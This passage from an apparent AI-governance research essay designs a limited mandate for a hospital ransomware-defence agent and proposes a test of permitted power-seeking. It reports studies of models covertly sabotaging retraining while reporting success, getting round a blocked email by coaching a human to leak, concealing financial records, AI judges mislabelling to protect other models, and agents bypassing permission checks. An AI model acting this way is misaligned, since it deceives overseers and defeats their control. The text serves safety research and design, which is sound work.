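This rule suits an agent that has only constraints and might come to care whether other people obey them. It limits the hospital agent less, because that agent's protective goal comes from its instructions. Under the rule, a model may consider resources when they are "strictly instrumental" to following instructions, and more computing power is instrumental to stopping ransomware.

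Another root rule narrows this gap by requiring the model and the user to agree, before the model acts on its own, on which sub-goals it may pursue, what it may spend and access, and when it must stop to ask. Every such scope needs a shutdown timer. The model may not hack, deceive, acquire resources or start sub-agents unless the instructions explicitly authorise it, and any sub-agents must work under the same scope. The model may not exceed the scope even when doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. But if a broader scope would substantially improve the results, OpenAI wants the model to say so and seek approval. A protective agent would nearly always have a reason to ask, because it could nearly always do better with a broader scope.

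When two root-level principles conflict, the model should default to inaction. A chatbot can do this by declining to answer, but it is less clear what inaction means for an agent that already runs a firewall. If the firewall's blocks expire every hour unless the agent renews them, doing nothing lets the attackers back in. The mandate therefore has to define inaction for the agent, including whether it should keep renewing existing blocks.

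OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the rules on objectives and scope to September 2025, and the entry for an update on 18 August 2026 mentions no change to either. A larger revision on 29 October 2026 reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged. New passages tell models to support oversight and shutdown, and not to get round a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. The rule on controlling side effects moved from root level to user level, where users can explicitly override it. An authority that prefers the October 2025 wording should put it in its own mandate, because later models may not follow it by default.

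### A procedure for reporting

In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that agents should be able to report wrongdoing by the organisations that make or deploy them. They reject "random snitching", such as an agent emailing officials or posting on social media on its own initiative. An agent would report only through authorised channels, starting with internal compliance staff, then an independent auditor, then a regulator.

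Suppose the agent finds records showing that the health authority has illegally concealed several successful attacks. The procedure would work like this:

1. The agent sends its claim and evidence to the authority's compliance office.
2. The institution that runs the procedure checks whether the report breaches a duty of secrecy, and whether it came through an authorised channel.
3. It screens the report. The agent must have had access to the material through its role, and must allege non-trivial wrongdoing. The claim must also be coherent and consistent with reliable evidence, such as logs.
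4. It checks that the agent started at the right level. Only an urgent case may skip compliance and go straight to the auditor or regulator.
5. If the report passes, the institution replaces the agent's identity with a pseudonym, restricts access to the disclosed material and opens an investigation. Only designated investigators can look up the identity, and the system logs each time they do.
6. If compliance fails to act within set limits, the case can move up the ladder.
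7. If the agent breached secrecy and the report failed these tests, the institution treats it as an unauthorised disclosure. It can impose a sanction, and it records the misuse so that it can review the channel later.

Slavkovik and colleagues call this a sketch and warn that attackers might exploit a reporting channel to extract secrets. The sketch covers only wrongdoing by an agent's maker or deployer, while the hospital agent mostly sees attacks by outsiders. The authority could still use a similar ladder for both.

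OpenAI's October 2025 rule listed whistleblowing among the aims a model must not adopt. The two approaches are compatible if the authority instructs the agent to make the reports before the authority has anything to hide, because the agent is then following instructions.

Reporting takes less power than enforcing because the agent doesn't have to defeat anyone. In the contest model, a protector's chance of stopping a violation falls as the offender gets stronger, but a report is just as easy to send whether the offender has ten machines or ten thousand. The agent needs only evidence and a working channel. The police or a court use any force needed, under rules that already bind them.

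An agent that reports still has some reason to seek more access, since it can report more if it sees more. Screening would reject evidence from a break-in but not logs that a supplier willingly shared. Reports can also give the agent power, because if officials suspend every firm it names, it is in effect deciding which firms to suspend. Officials should therefore check the evidence themselves and track how often the agent is wrong.

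### A mandate for the hospital agent

The following mandate would replace the agent's original instructions. Its figures are illustrative. An agent could follow every clause and still find a way to gain more power.

#### Persons protected

> The agent protects the forty hospitals whose networks are listed in the annex. Attacks on anyone else matter to it only if they endanger those networks.

The annex lists networks rather than hospitals because the agent's responsibilities could otherwise grow without anyone deciding that they should. A clause covering "all hospitals in the region" would be simpler, but it would give the agent more to protect whenever a new hospital opened. If the annex listed hospitals by name and one of them took over six clinics and a laboratory, the agent could claim seven more networks. The agent's responsibilities could still grow if hospitals moved other organisations'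 machines onto a listed network, so the authority should count the machines every year.

#### Harms covered

> The agent protects against ransomware. It should block a detected attack within five minutes and restore locked files within a day. It has done enough if it passes the authority's tests of both requirements.

If the goal were to make attacks as rare as possible, the agent would always have more to do. Even with a fixed target, it could interpret "ransomware" broadly enough to cover email and staff training, as described earlier. The authority can prevent this by specifying that an attack starts when someone tries to enter a listed network without permission, and that the agent may only report earlier signs.

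#### Permitted means

> The agent may warn people, block addresses at a listed hospital's firewall, disconnect machines other than medical devices, and restore files. It may do nothing else to stop an attack, and may not get others to do what it may not do itself. If its rules conflict, it keeps existing blocks in place, starts nothing new and calls the duty officer.

In the earlier example, the agent's original instructions listed forbidden acts and allowed it to sign agreements, which is how it expanded to two hundred hospitals. A list of permitted acts is safer because the authority doesn't have to foresee every route to power, but useful new measures have to wait for approval.

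An agent can also misuse a permitted action. It could block all 65,536 addresses of a small internet provider at once and keep the block in place until the provider agreed to share its traffic. The agent should therefore need a hospital technician's approval for any block that covers more than a hundred addresses or lasts longer than a day.

#### Ceiling on resources and access

> The agent, its copies and its helpers may together spend up to $2 million a year and use no more computing power than the agent has now. The agent has administrator rights at a hospital only from the start of an attack there until the files are restored.

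A ceiling on total spending limits what an agent can build up in small steps. If the authority only requires an official to approve each purchase above $10,000, the agent could make 200 purchases of $9,999 each and spend $1,999,800 without asking anyone.

The clause limits what the agent *uses* because the agent might not need to own anything to gain power. For example, it could advise hospitals to buy powerful machines and then offer to run them.

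#### Who may extend the mandate

> Only the authority's board may widen the mandate, at most once a year and by a public vote. The agent reports the targets it missed, but does not propose new powers for itself.

The alternative is to let the agent ask whenever a broader scope would help, as OpenAI wanted in October 2025. That works well for an assistant booking a trip, because the user can easily judge the request. But a protective agent could ask every week for years. If each request independently had a 10 per cent chance of approval, the agent would gain about five extensions a year on average, with a 99.6 per cent chance of at least one in any given year.

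Under the clause, the agent could still word each report of a missed target so that more access seemed to be the only remedy. Someone other than the agent should therefore write the options for the board. These should include at least one that gives the agent no more power, such as buying new equipment for the three slow hospitals and giving their technicians control of it.

#### Reporting

> The agent reports every block, disconnection and missed attack to the security office the same day. If it sees a serious threat outside its mandate, it reports that too and warns whoever is in danger. It reports evidence of wrongdoing by the authority to the compliance office, then to the auditor if that office has not acted within a week, and then to the regulator. If patients are in immediate danger, the agent may go straight to the auditor or regulator.

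The authority could let the agent deal directly with police forces and journalists. Help might come sooner, but the agent would gain contacts and influence that nobody supervised. It could also gain influence by sending too many reports. Officials who receive five hundred a day will soon ask the agent to summarise them, and it will then choose what they see, so the auditor should read a random sample of the original logs.

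#### Expiry and handover

> The mandate ends after twelve months unless the board votes to renew it. When it ends, the agent's credentials stop working, and the hospitals' technicians or a second supplier take over.

An agent that stays until its successor performs as well would stay forever if it were better than every available successor, even though this rule may seem kinder to patients. An expiry date doesn't fully solve this, because an agent can obey it and still win renewal every year by being the only one able to do the work. By 2014, repeated renewals had kept some of the UN's protection mandates running for 13 years.

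The successor should run the networks for one weekend every six months. The successor, rather than the agent, should also certify that the passwords and instructions it received are good enough, since the agent might find fault with every candidate. The agent must also be safe to stop in the middle of an attack. OpenAI suggested in October 2025 that models prepare for sudden shutdown by backing up before irreversible steps and recording how to reverse what they have done.

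### Harms the agent will see and not stop

Under this mandate, the agent will sometimes have to let an attack succeed. If a gang gives up on a listed hospital and attacks an unlisted clinic next door, the agent is allowed to warn the clinic but not to defend it. Even when the agent identifies the server that controls an attack, it may have to leave the server running. If ransomware reaches a medical device, the agent has to wait for someone to unplug the device.

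In an earlier example, the agent faced twenty attacks a year and stopped twelve, but would have stopped eighteen with access to an internet provider's traffic. Refusing that access means six more successful attacks a year. Good backups would reduce most of these to a day's delay, but a day's delay can seriously harm some patients.

In return, the authority gets some protection against the agent's own failures. Suppose that with the wider access, one fault or stolen password could bring down all forty hospitals at once. If that counts as forty successful attacks, the access does more harm than good only when the yearly chance of such a failure is above 15 per cent. Few authorities would use an agent that unreliable, so by a simple count of attacks, the wider access does more good than harm.

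The simple count is misleading, though, because patients can't go to the next hospital if all forty are down. If this made the failure ten times as bad, the threshold would be 1.5 per cent a year, and it would be hard to show that a new agent would fail less often than that. The count also leaves out domination, which is a reason to refuse the access even if the agent never fails.

Before hospitals join, the authority should tell them about the six attacks. It should also make a named official responsible for acting on the agent's warnings. Without one, the agent may only accumulate accurate reports, as the caseworker who visited Joshua DeShaney did.

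### Wider powers in an emergency

Suppose ransomware is spreading through all forty hospitals at three in the morning, the duty officer isn't answering, and the agent could stop the attack by breaking into an outside server and wiping it. It seems absurd to hold the agent to limits written for ordinary circumstances. Ambulance drivers are allowed to go through red lights, and the UN's record shows that many people can suffer while a protector waits for permission.

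The authority can meet much of this need by approving specific measures in advance. For example, it could allow the agent to disconnect every listed hospital from the internet for two hours if the hospitals' own alarms reported locked files in at least three places. The connection would return automatically unless a person extended the cut, and a reviewer would examine each use. The hospitals already own the controls this requires. An agent with a general power to do whatever an emergency requires would have to prepare for any emergency, so it would need tools for breaking into outside servers. It would have those tools even when there was no emergency.

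The agent shouldn't be able to declare an emergency on its judgment alone. If it checks for one every hour and is wrong once in 10,000 checks, it will declare about four false emergencies in five years. If real ones happen once in five years, most of the emergencies it declares will be false. Attackers could also fake an emergency to make the agent shut down the hospitals for them. OpenAI anticipated a similar trick in October 2025, when it told models not to reinterpret their rules in response to a message claiming that thousands of people will die.

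The urgency exception that Slavkovik and colleagues propose is a better model because it lets an agent reach a more senior official sooner without giving it any new power over people. The hospital agent could likewise have a list of five people to call, any of whom could authorise further measures within the law.

None of this helps if the attack is unforeseen, nobody answers, and no approved measure works. The agent would then keep to its limits, and the hospitals would lose files that a less restricted agent might have saved. The board could add a measure for that kind of attack afterwards. This approach is reasonable for ransomware, since hospitals with tested backups can usually recover. It is much weaker for a catastrophe that people can't recover from, because the board would have no chance to learn from it.

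## Testing AI agents for unauthorised protective action

A written mandate limits an agent only if the agent follows it, so the health authority should test the hospital agent before trusting it with forty networks. Researchers have put many AI models into simulated workplaces where a model could prevent harm by doing something nobody had authorised, and some models did so. But these experiments mostly count forbidden acts. A different test is needed to measure whether the hospital agent would gain power through a series of permitted acts, which is its most likely route.

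### What counts as blowing the whistle

*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal et al., 2025) introduced WhistleBench, a dataset for measuring how likely a language model is to blow the whistle. Under the paper's definition, which Slavkovik and colleagues quote, the model must try to send information outside the conversation without the user's explicit instruction or confirmation. Examples include emailing a government official, a media contact or an internal authority, and saving incriminating messages in an unapproved place without the user's knowledge.

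Under this wide definition, an agent that alerts its own organisation's compliance office scores the same as one that emails a newspaper, and an agent that saves a copy scores even if it never sends it. A high rate could therefore come from a careful agent that uses internal channels or from a reckless one, so a tester should count each kind of recipient separately. Some protective acts don't involve outsiders. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026) cites a case in which a Sonnet model detected instructions planted in its material and warned its user, sometimes at the expense of its task.

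Models also seem to rate whistleblowers more favourably than people do. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), five models rated a man who had reported wrongdoing at a clinic 0.59 to 2.40 scale points more prosocial than human respondents did, and four recent Claude models showed the same pattern. These ratings are evidence about attitudes, and a model that approves of whistleblowers may not report wrongdoing itself.

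### Agents that step in uninvited

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested how models from six developers acted in workplace scenarios, running each model 20 times per scenario. Another AI played the model's coworkers, and GPT-5.5 classified the transcripts.

In one scenario, the model is a research agent at an AI company. Its team plans to retrain another AI, and the project lead has overruled the agent's objection that this would leave that AI unable to withdraw its consent. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the key training data with zeros, so the job appeared to succeed but did not remove the other AI's ability to withdraw consent. Gemini reported success and admitted the change only when the lead asked directly. In many other runs, models blocked or altered the job but told the team.

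In another scenario, the model finds evidence that its company is publishing a misleading safety result, and managers reject its concerns. Here the researchers counted a leak only if the model itself sent confidential information outside the company without authorisation.

| Model | Interfered openly with retraining (of 20) | Interfered covertly (of 20) | Leaked to outsiders (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
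| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The researchers also ran a thirteenth model, Gemini 3 Flash, only in the leaking scenario, where it leaked once. Claude Opus 4.7 interfered least often with the retraining but leaked most often, so testing only one scenario could have made it look like either the most or the least restrained model. Twenty runs also give only a rough estimate of how often a model leaks, since three leaks are compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 36 per cent, and no leaks with a rate as high as 16 per cent.

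The count of leaks doesn't include information that the model gets out through another person. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the email. The model then turned to Jenny, a hesitant junior researcher. It gave her evidence, told her that other laboratories were praising the misleading result, and helped her word a post that would look like an ordinary question about methods. It also told her that it wouldn't ask her to sacrifice her career, and she posted the question.

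Lynch and colleagues have no reliable automated way to detect this kind of coaching, because each message looks reasonable on its own. Of all their results, the coaching comes closest to permissible power accumulation. The agent lacked a permission, so it worked through someone who had it. The hospital agent's mandate forbids this, but a monitor that checked one message at a time could easily miss it.

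A tester should also check whether the agent helps to hide wrongdoing, because a test that counted only unauthorised interventions would give a model that always helped a better score than one that sometimes intervened. In a third scenario, a founder who is closing his company wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. GPT-5.5 altered the records to conceal evidence in 13 of 20 runs. In another run, it warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop.

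### Judges that protect other models' behaviour

Lynch and colleagues' most tightly controlled experiment tested AI judges, which are models that grade the behaviour of other models. Each judge read transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an instruction to help with mass surveillance, and had to label whether the model had followed it. The correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers used 18 transcripts and made 90 calls to each judge in each condition. The conditions differed only in the information in the prompt about how the judge's label would be used.

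When the prompt said that developers would train future models against behaviour labelled non-compliant, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of calls and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74.4 per cent. The rates fell to 16.7 and 3.3 per cent when the prompt said that developers would instead train against behaviour labelled compliant. Four judges from other developers gave the wrong label in 1.1 to 14.4 per cent of calls under the first prompt. These judges may not be more reliable in general, because every transcript showed a Claude model defending values that Claude models often treat as important.

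Under a stricter definition of compliance, Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell to 6.7 per cent, but the model gave no valid label in about three-quarters of calls, usually because it refused. When the researchers kept the original definition but added an option to decline, Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7 per cent of calls.

These results give some support to D'Alessandro's suggestion that an AI with rules for its own conduct may come to care whether others follow them. Nobody had asked the judges to protect the refusals. Some wrote that an honest label would discourage other AIs from refusing harmful requests, which fits his argument from shared reasons. Others wrote about the training of "future versions of me", which is closer to his argument about an AI's own future acts. A model's written reasoning may not show why it acted, but the judges changed their labels when only the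 stated use of the labels changed, so the expected consequence evidently affected their labelling.

The experiment also gives the authority a practical reason not to rely on an AI judge to grade a protective agent, because the judge might share the agent's goal and excuse its actions.

### From simulations to real use

The authority can't infer from these rates how often a model would interfere in ordinary work. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined them against particular models. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In Anthropic's earlier study, *Agentic misalignment*, a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no such pattern in the retraining scenario. It mentioned a possible evaluation in 12 of its 20 runs and interfered covertly in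 seven of those, compared with four of the other eight.

Developers' reports include some evidence from actual use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started helper agents with their permission checks switched off. Such cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of the model outputs Anthropic monitored. In these cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

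That finding is less reassuring for a protective agent, because its task is to stop attacks. The percentage is also a share of all outputs, including those in which no permission limit blocked the agent. If such a limit blocked it in only one output in 1,000, then 0.01 per cent of all outputs would be a tenth of the blocked cases.

Reports on other models are mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 found that the model sometimes took risky actions without asking permission. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 in "self-initiated risky behavior". That category covers more than protective action, so the improvement can't show whether models have become less likely to intervene for other people's sake.

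### When only a harmful act will serve the goal

In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) studied what a model does when it must either cause harm or give up its goal. They paired each of 14 goals with each of 18 harmful acts to make 252 conflicts, and tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

A model that leaks company secrets to avoid being taken offline for ten minutes is protecting its own goal, not other people. But six of the study's 14 goals did concern other people, such as preventing a public hospital from closing or a hundred people from dying. The main results combine these protective goals with the rest.

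The researchers first had the model compare goals with goals and harms with harms, which gave each goal an importance score and each harm a severity score. They then asked it to choose between a harmful act and the loss of a goal. A simple rule, the effect of importance minus the effect of severity, explained about 56 per cent of the variation in the model's choices in conflicts held back for testing. A more important goal made the model more willing to cause harm, by roughly the same amount whatever the harm was.

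An agent with side constraints shouldn't choose this way. The researchers checked whether the model treated whole categories of harm, such as deception, as specially protected, and found little sign that it did. A designer therefore can't assume that a model will treat a rule as absolute just because it is worded that way. Describing the stakes of a protective goal dramatically might also make the model more willing to break the rule.

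The model's behaviour also depended on how it had to respond. The researchers put 94 of the conflicts into short stories and collected ten responses to each. The model chose the harmful act in 48 per cent of responses when it described its next step in words, but in 74 per cent when it had to issue a command to a tool. An authority that only interviewed its agent might therefore underestimate how often the agent would choose a harmful act.

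For a more realistic test, the researchers placed the same 94 conflicts in a simulated mailbox and ran each version 1,880 times. An AI judge classified how each run ended. The overall rate of harm is the share of runs that reached a decision multiplied by the share of those decisions that were harmful.

| What the model had to work out | Runs that reached a decision | Harmful share of those decisions | Harmful share of all runs |
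|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the prompt gave the facts and the harmful act | 77% | 59% | 45% |
| Which act would save the goal | 59% | 43% | 25% |
| The facts as well as the act | 16% | 18% | 3% |

The 3 per cent figure is weak evidence of safety, because in 84 per cent of those runs the model neither took the harmful act nor refused it. A more capable model might find the relevant messages more often and so face the choice more often. The figures come from one fairly old model and rely partly on an AI judge, which agreed with a human on 25 of 30 sampled runs. The study also offered only harmful ways to save the goal, so it didn't test whether a model would gain power by permitted ones.

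### Training on a written deontology

*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* addresses the design question more directly because it trained models on different moral theories. The researchers started with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and wrote four constitutions based on consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics and subordination to humans. For each constitution, they trained a model on 1,000 examples, half of them about safety. They also trained narrower versions whose safety examples covered only harassment or only illegal acts.

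Article IX of the deontological constitution forbids breaking a constraint to prevent others' violations. Training on it could in principle produce an agent that keeps its own rules without policing anyone else, but the study's two main tests don't measure whether a model intervenes against other people's wrongdoing or seeks power. HarmBench tests whether a model helps with harmful requests, such as those involving weapons or cybercrime. The other test measures the model's agreement with 360 statements typical of different ethical outlooks.

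The results still matter for protective agents because the training affected behaviour beyond its examples. Before safety training, the model gave unsafe responses on HarmBench more than 90 per cent of the time. Narrow training lowered that rate by about 56 percentage points even in the least safe of the resulting models. The deontological models agreed with deontological statements more than the consequentialist models did, and agreed least with utilitarian ones.

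If 500 examples about harassment can shift a model's wider moral outlook, training it on rules for its own conduct might also change how it reacts to other people's conduct. A tester could check this by giving each of the four kinds of model a chance to stop someone else's violation. Even a deontological model that always obeyed Article IX could still gain power, because the article forbids only the breaking of constraints.

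### A test of permitted growth

In the contest model, a wider protective goal makes more power worth having. The experiment that would test whether actual agents behave this way is missing. It would keep an agent's constraints fixed, change its goal, and measure how much permitted power it gained.

Each agent would work in a simulated version of the hospital network for 30 simulated days. All agents would start with the same tools, budget and access, and would write the same daily status report. They would have the same list of forbidden acts, with no rule about growth. Only the goal would change:

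- **Own conduct:** do the daily report without breaking any rule.
- **Local protection:** do the same, and prevent ransomware attacks on the forty hospitals.
- **Universal protection:** do the same, and prevent ransomware attacks on anyone.
- **Billing:** do the same, and make the forty hospitals' billing as fast as possible.

The billing goal is there to show whether protection differs from any other ambitious task.

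During the 30 days, each agent would have twelve permitted but optional opportunities to gain access or resources. Four would help protect the forty hospitals, such as access to a supplier's logs. Another four would help protect only people elsewhere, such as a contract with hospitals in a distant region. The last four would only speed up billing. In each group, the agent would be offered two opportunities and would have to ask for the other two, because an agent might accept any offer without seeking more power. Each opportunity would have a stated drawback, such as a hospital laying off a technician.

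If agents gain power because it serves their goals, the results should look like this:

| Goal | Opportunities that help the forty hospitals | Opportunities that help only people elsewhere | Opportunities that help only billing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own conduct | Few taken | Few taken | Few taken |
| Local protection | Many taken | Few taken | Few taken |
| Universal protection | Many taken | Many taken | Few taken |
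| Billing | Few taken | Few taken | Many taken |

The testers should write 40 versions of the simulation, with different hospitals, attacks and offers, and run each version five times under each goal. That makes 200 runs per goal and 800 per model, or 4,800 for six models. If the number of opportunities taken, out of four, has a standard deviation of 1.5 between runs, and the effect of the goal has a standard deviation of 0.5 between versions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between two goals would be about 0.34 opportunities either side of the estimate. The test would then detect a true difference of 0.6 opportunities, or 15 percentage points, about nine times in ten. The testers should check these assumptions in a small pilot.

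Several precautions follow from the earlier experiments. The testers should fix all 40 versions before running any of the models being compared, so that they don't tune the scenarios to one model's weaknesses. They should use the simulator's own records to measure the access and resources gained, so that the result doesn't depend on an AI judge. Those records should also show which opportunities the agent read about, so that an agent isn't counted as turning down an opportunity it never found. The testers should report rule-breaking separately and check whether the results change when a model mentions being tested, although a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

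### What result would count against the argument

The most important comparison is between local protection and own conduct, on the four opportunities that would help the forty hospitals. If the 95 per cent interval for the difference were entirely below 0.6 opportunities in at least five of the six models, that would be evidence against the claim that protective goals lead current agents to gather power by permitted means. The evidence would be especially strong if the agents had read about the opportunities and could explain afterwards how the extra access would have helped.

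Other results would weaken narrower claims. If agents with the universal goal took no more opportunities elsewhere than agents with the local goal, limiting a mandate's scope would matter less in practice than the contest model suggests. If agents took most opportunities whatever their goal, the problem would be a general readiness to accept power. If the billing agents took as many billing opportunities as agents with the local goal took protective ones, designers would need to worry about ambitious goals of every kind, not protective goals in particular.

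None of these results would refute the argument that a protective goal gives an agent a reason to gain power, because an agent can have a reason and not act on it. A test of 30 simulated days also could not show what an agent would do over ten years. But if local protectors took many more of the helpful opportunities, the authority could repeat that condition with one clause of its mandate added at a time, such as the ceiling on resources or the annual expiry date, to find out which clauses reduce the difference.
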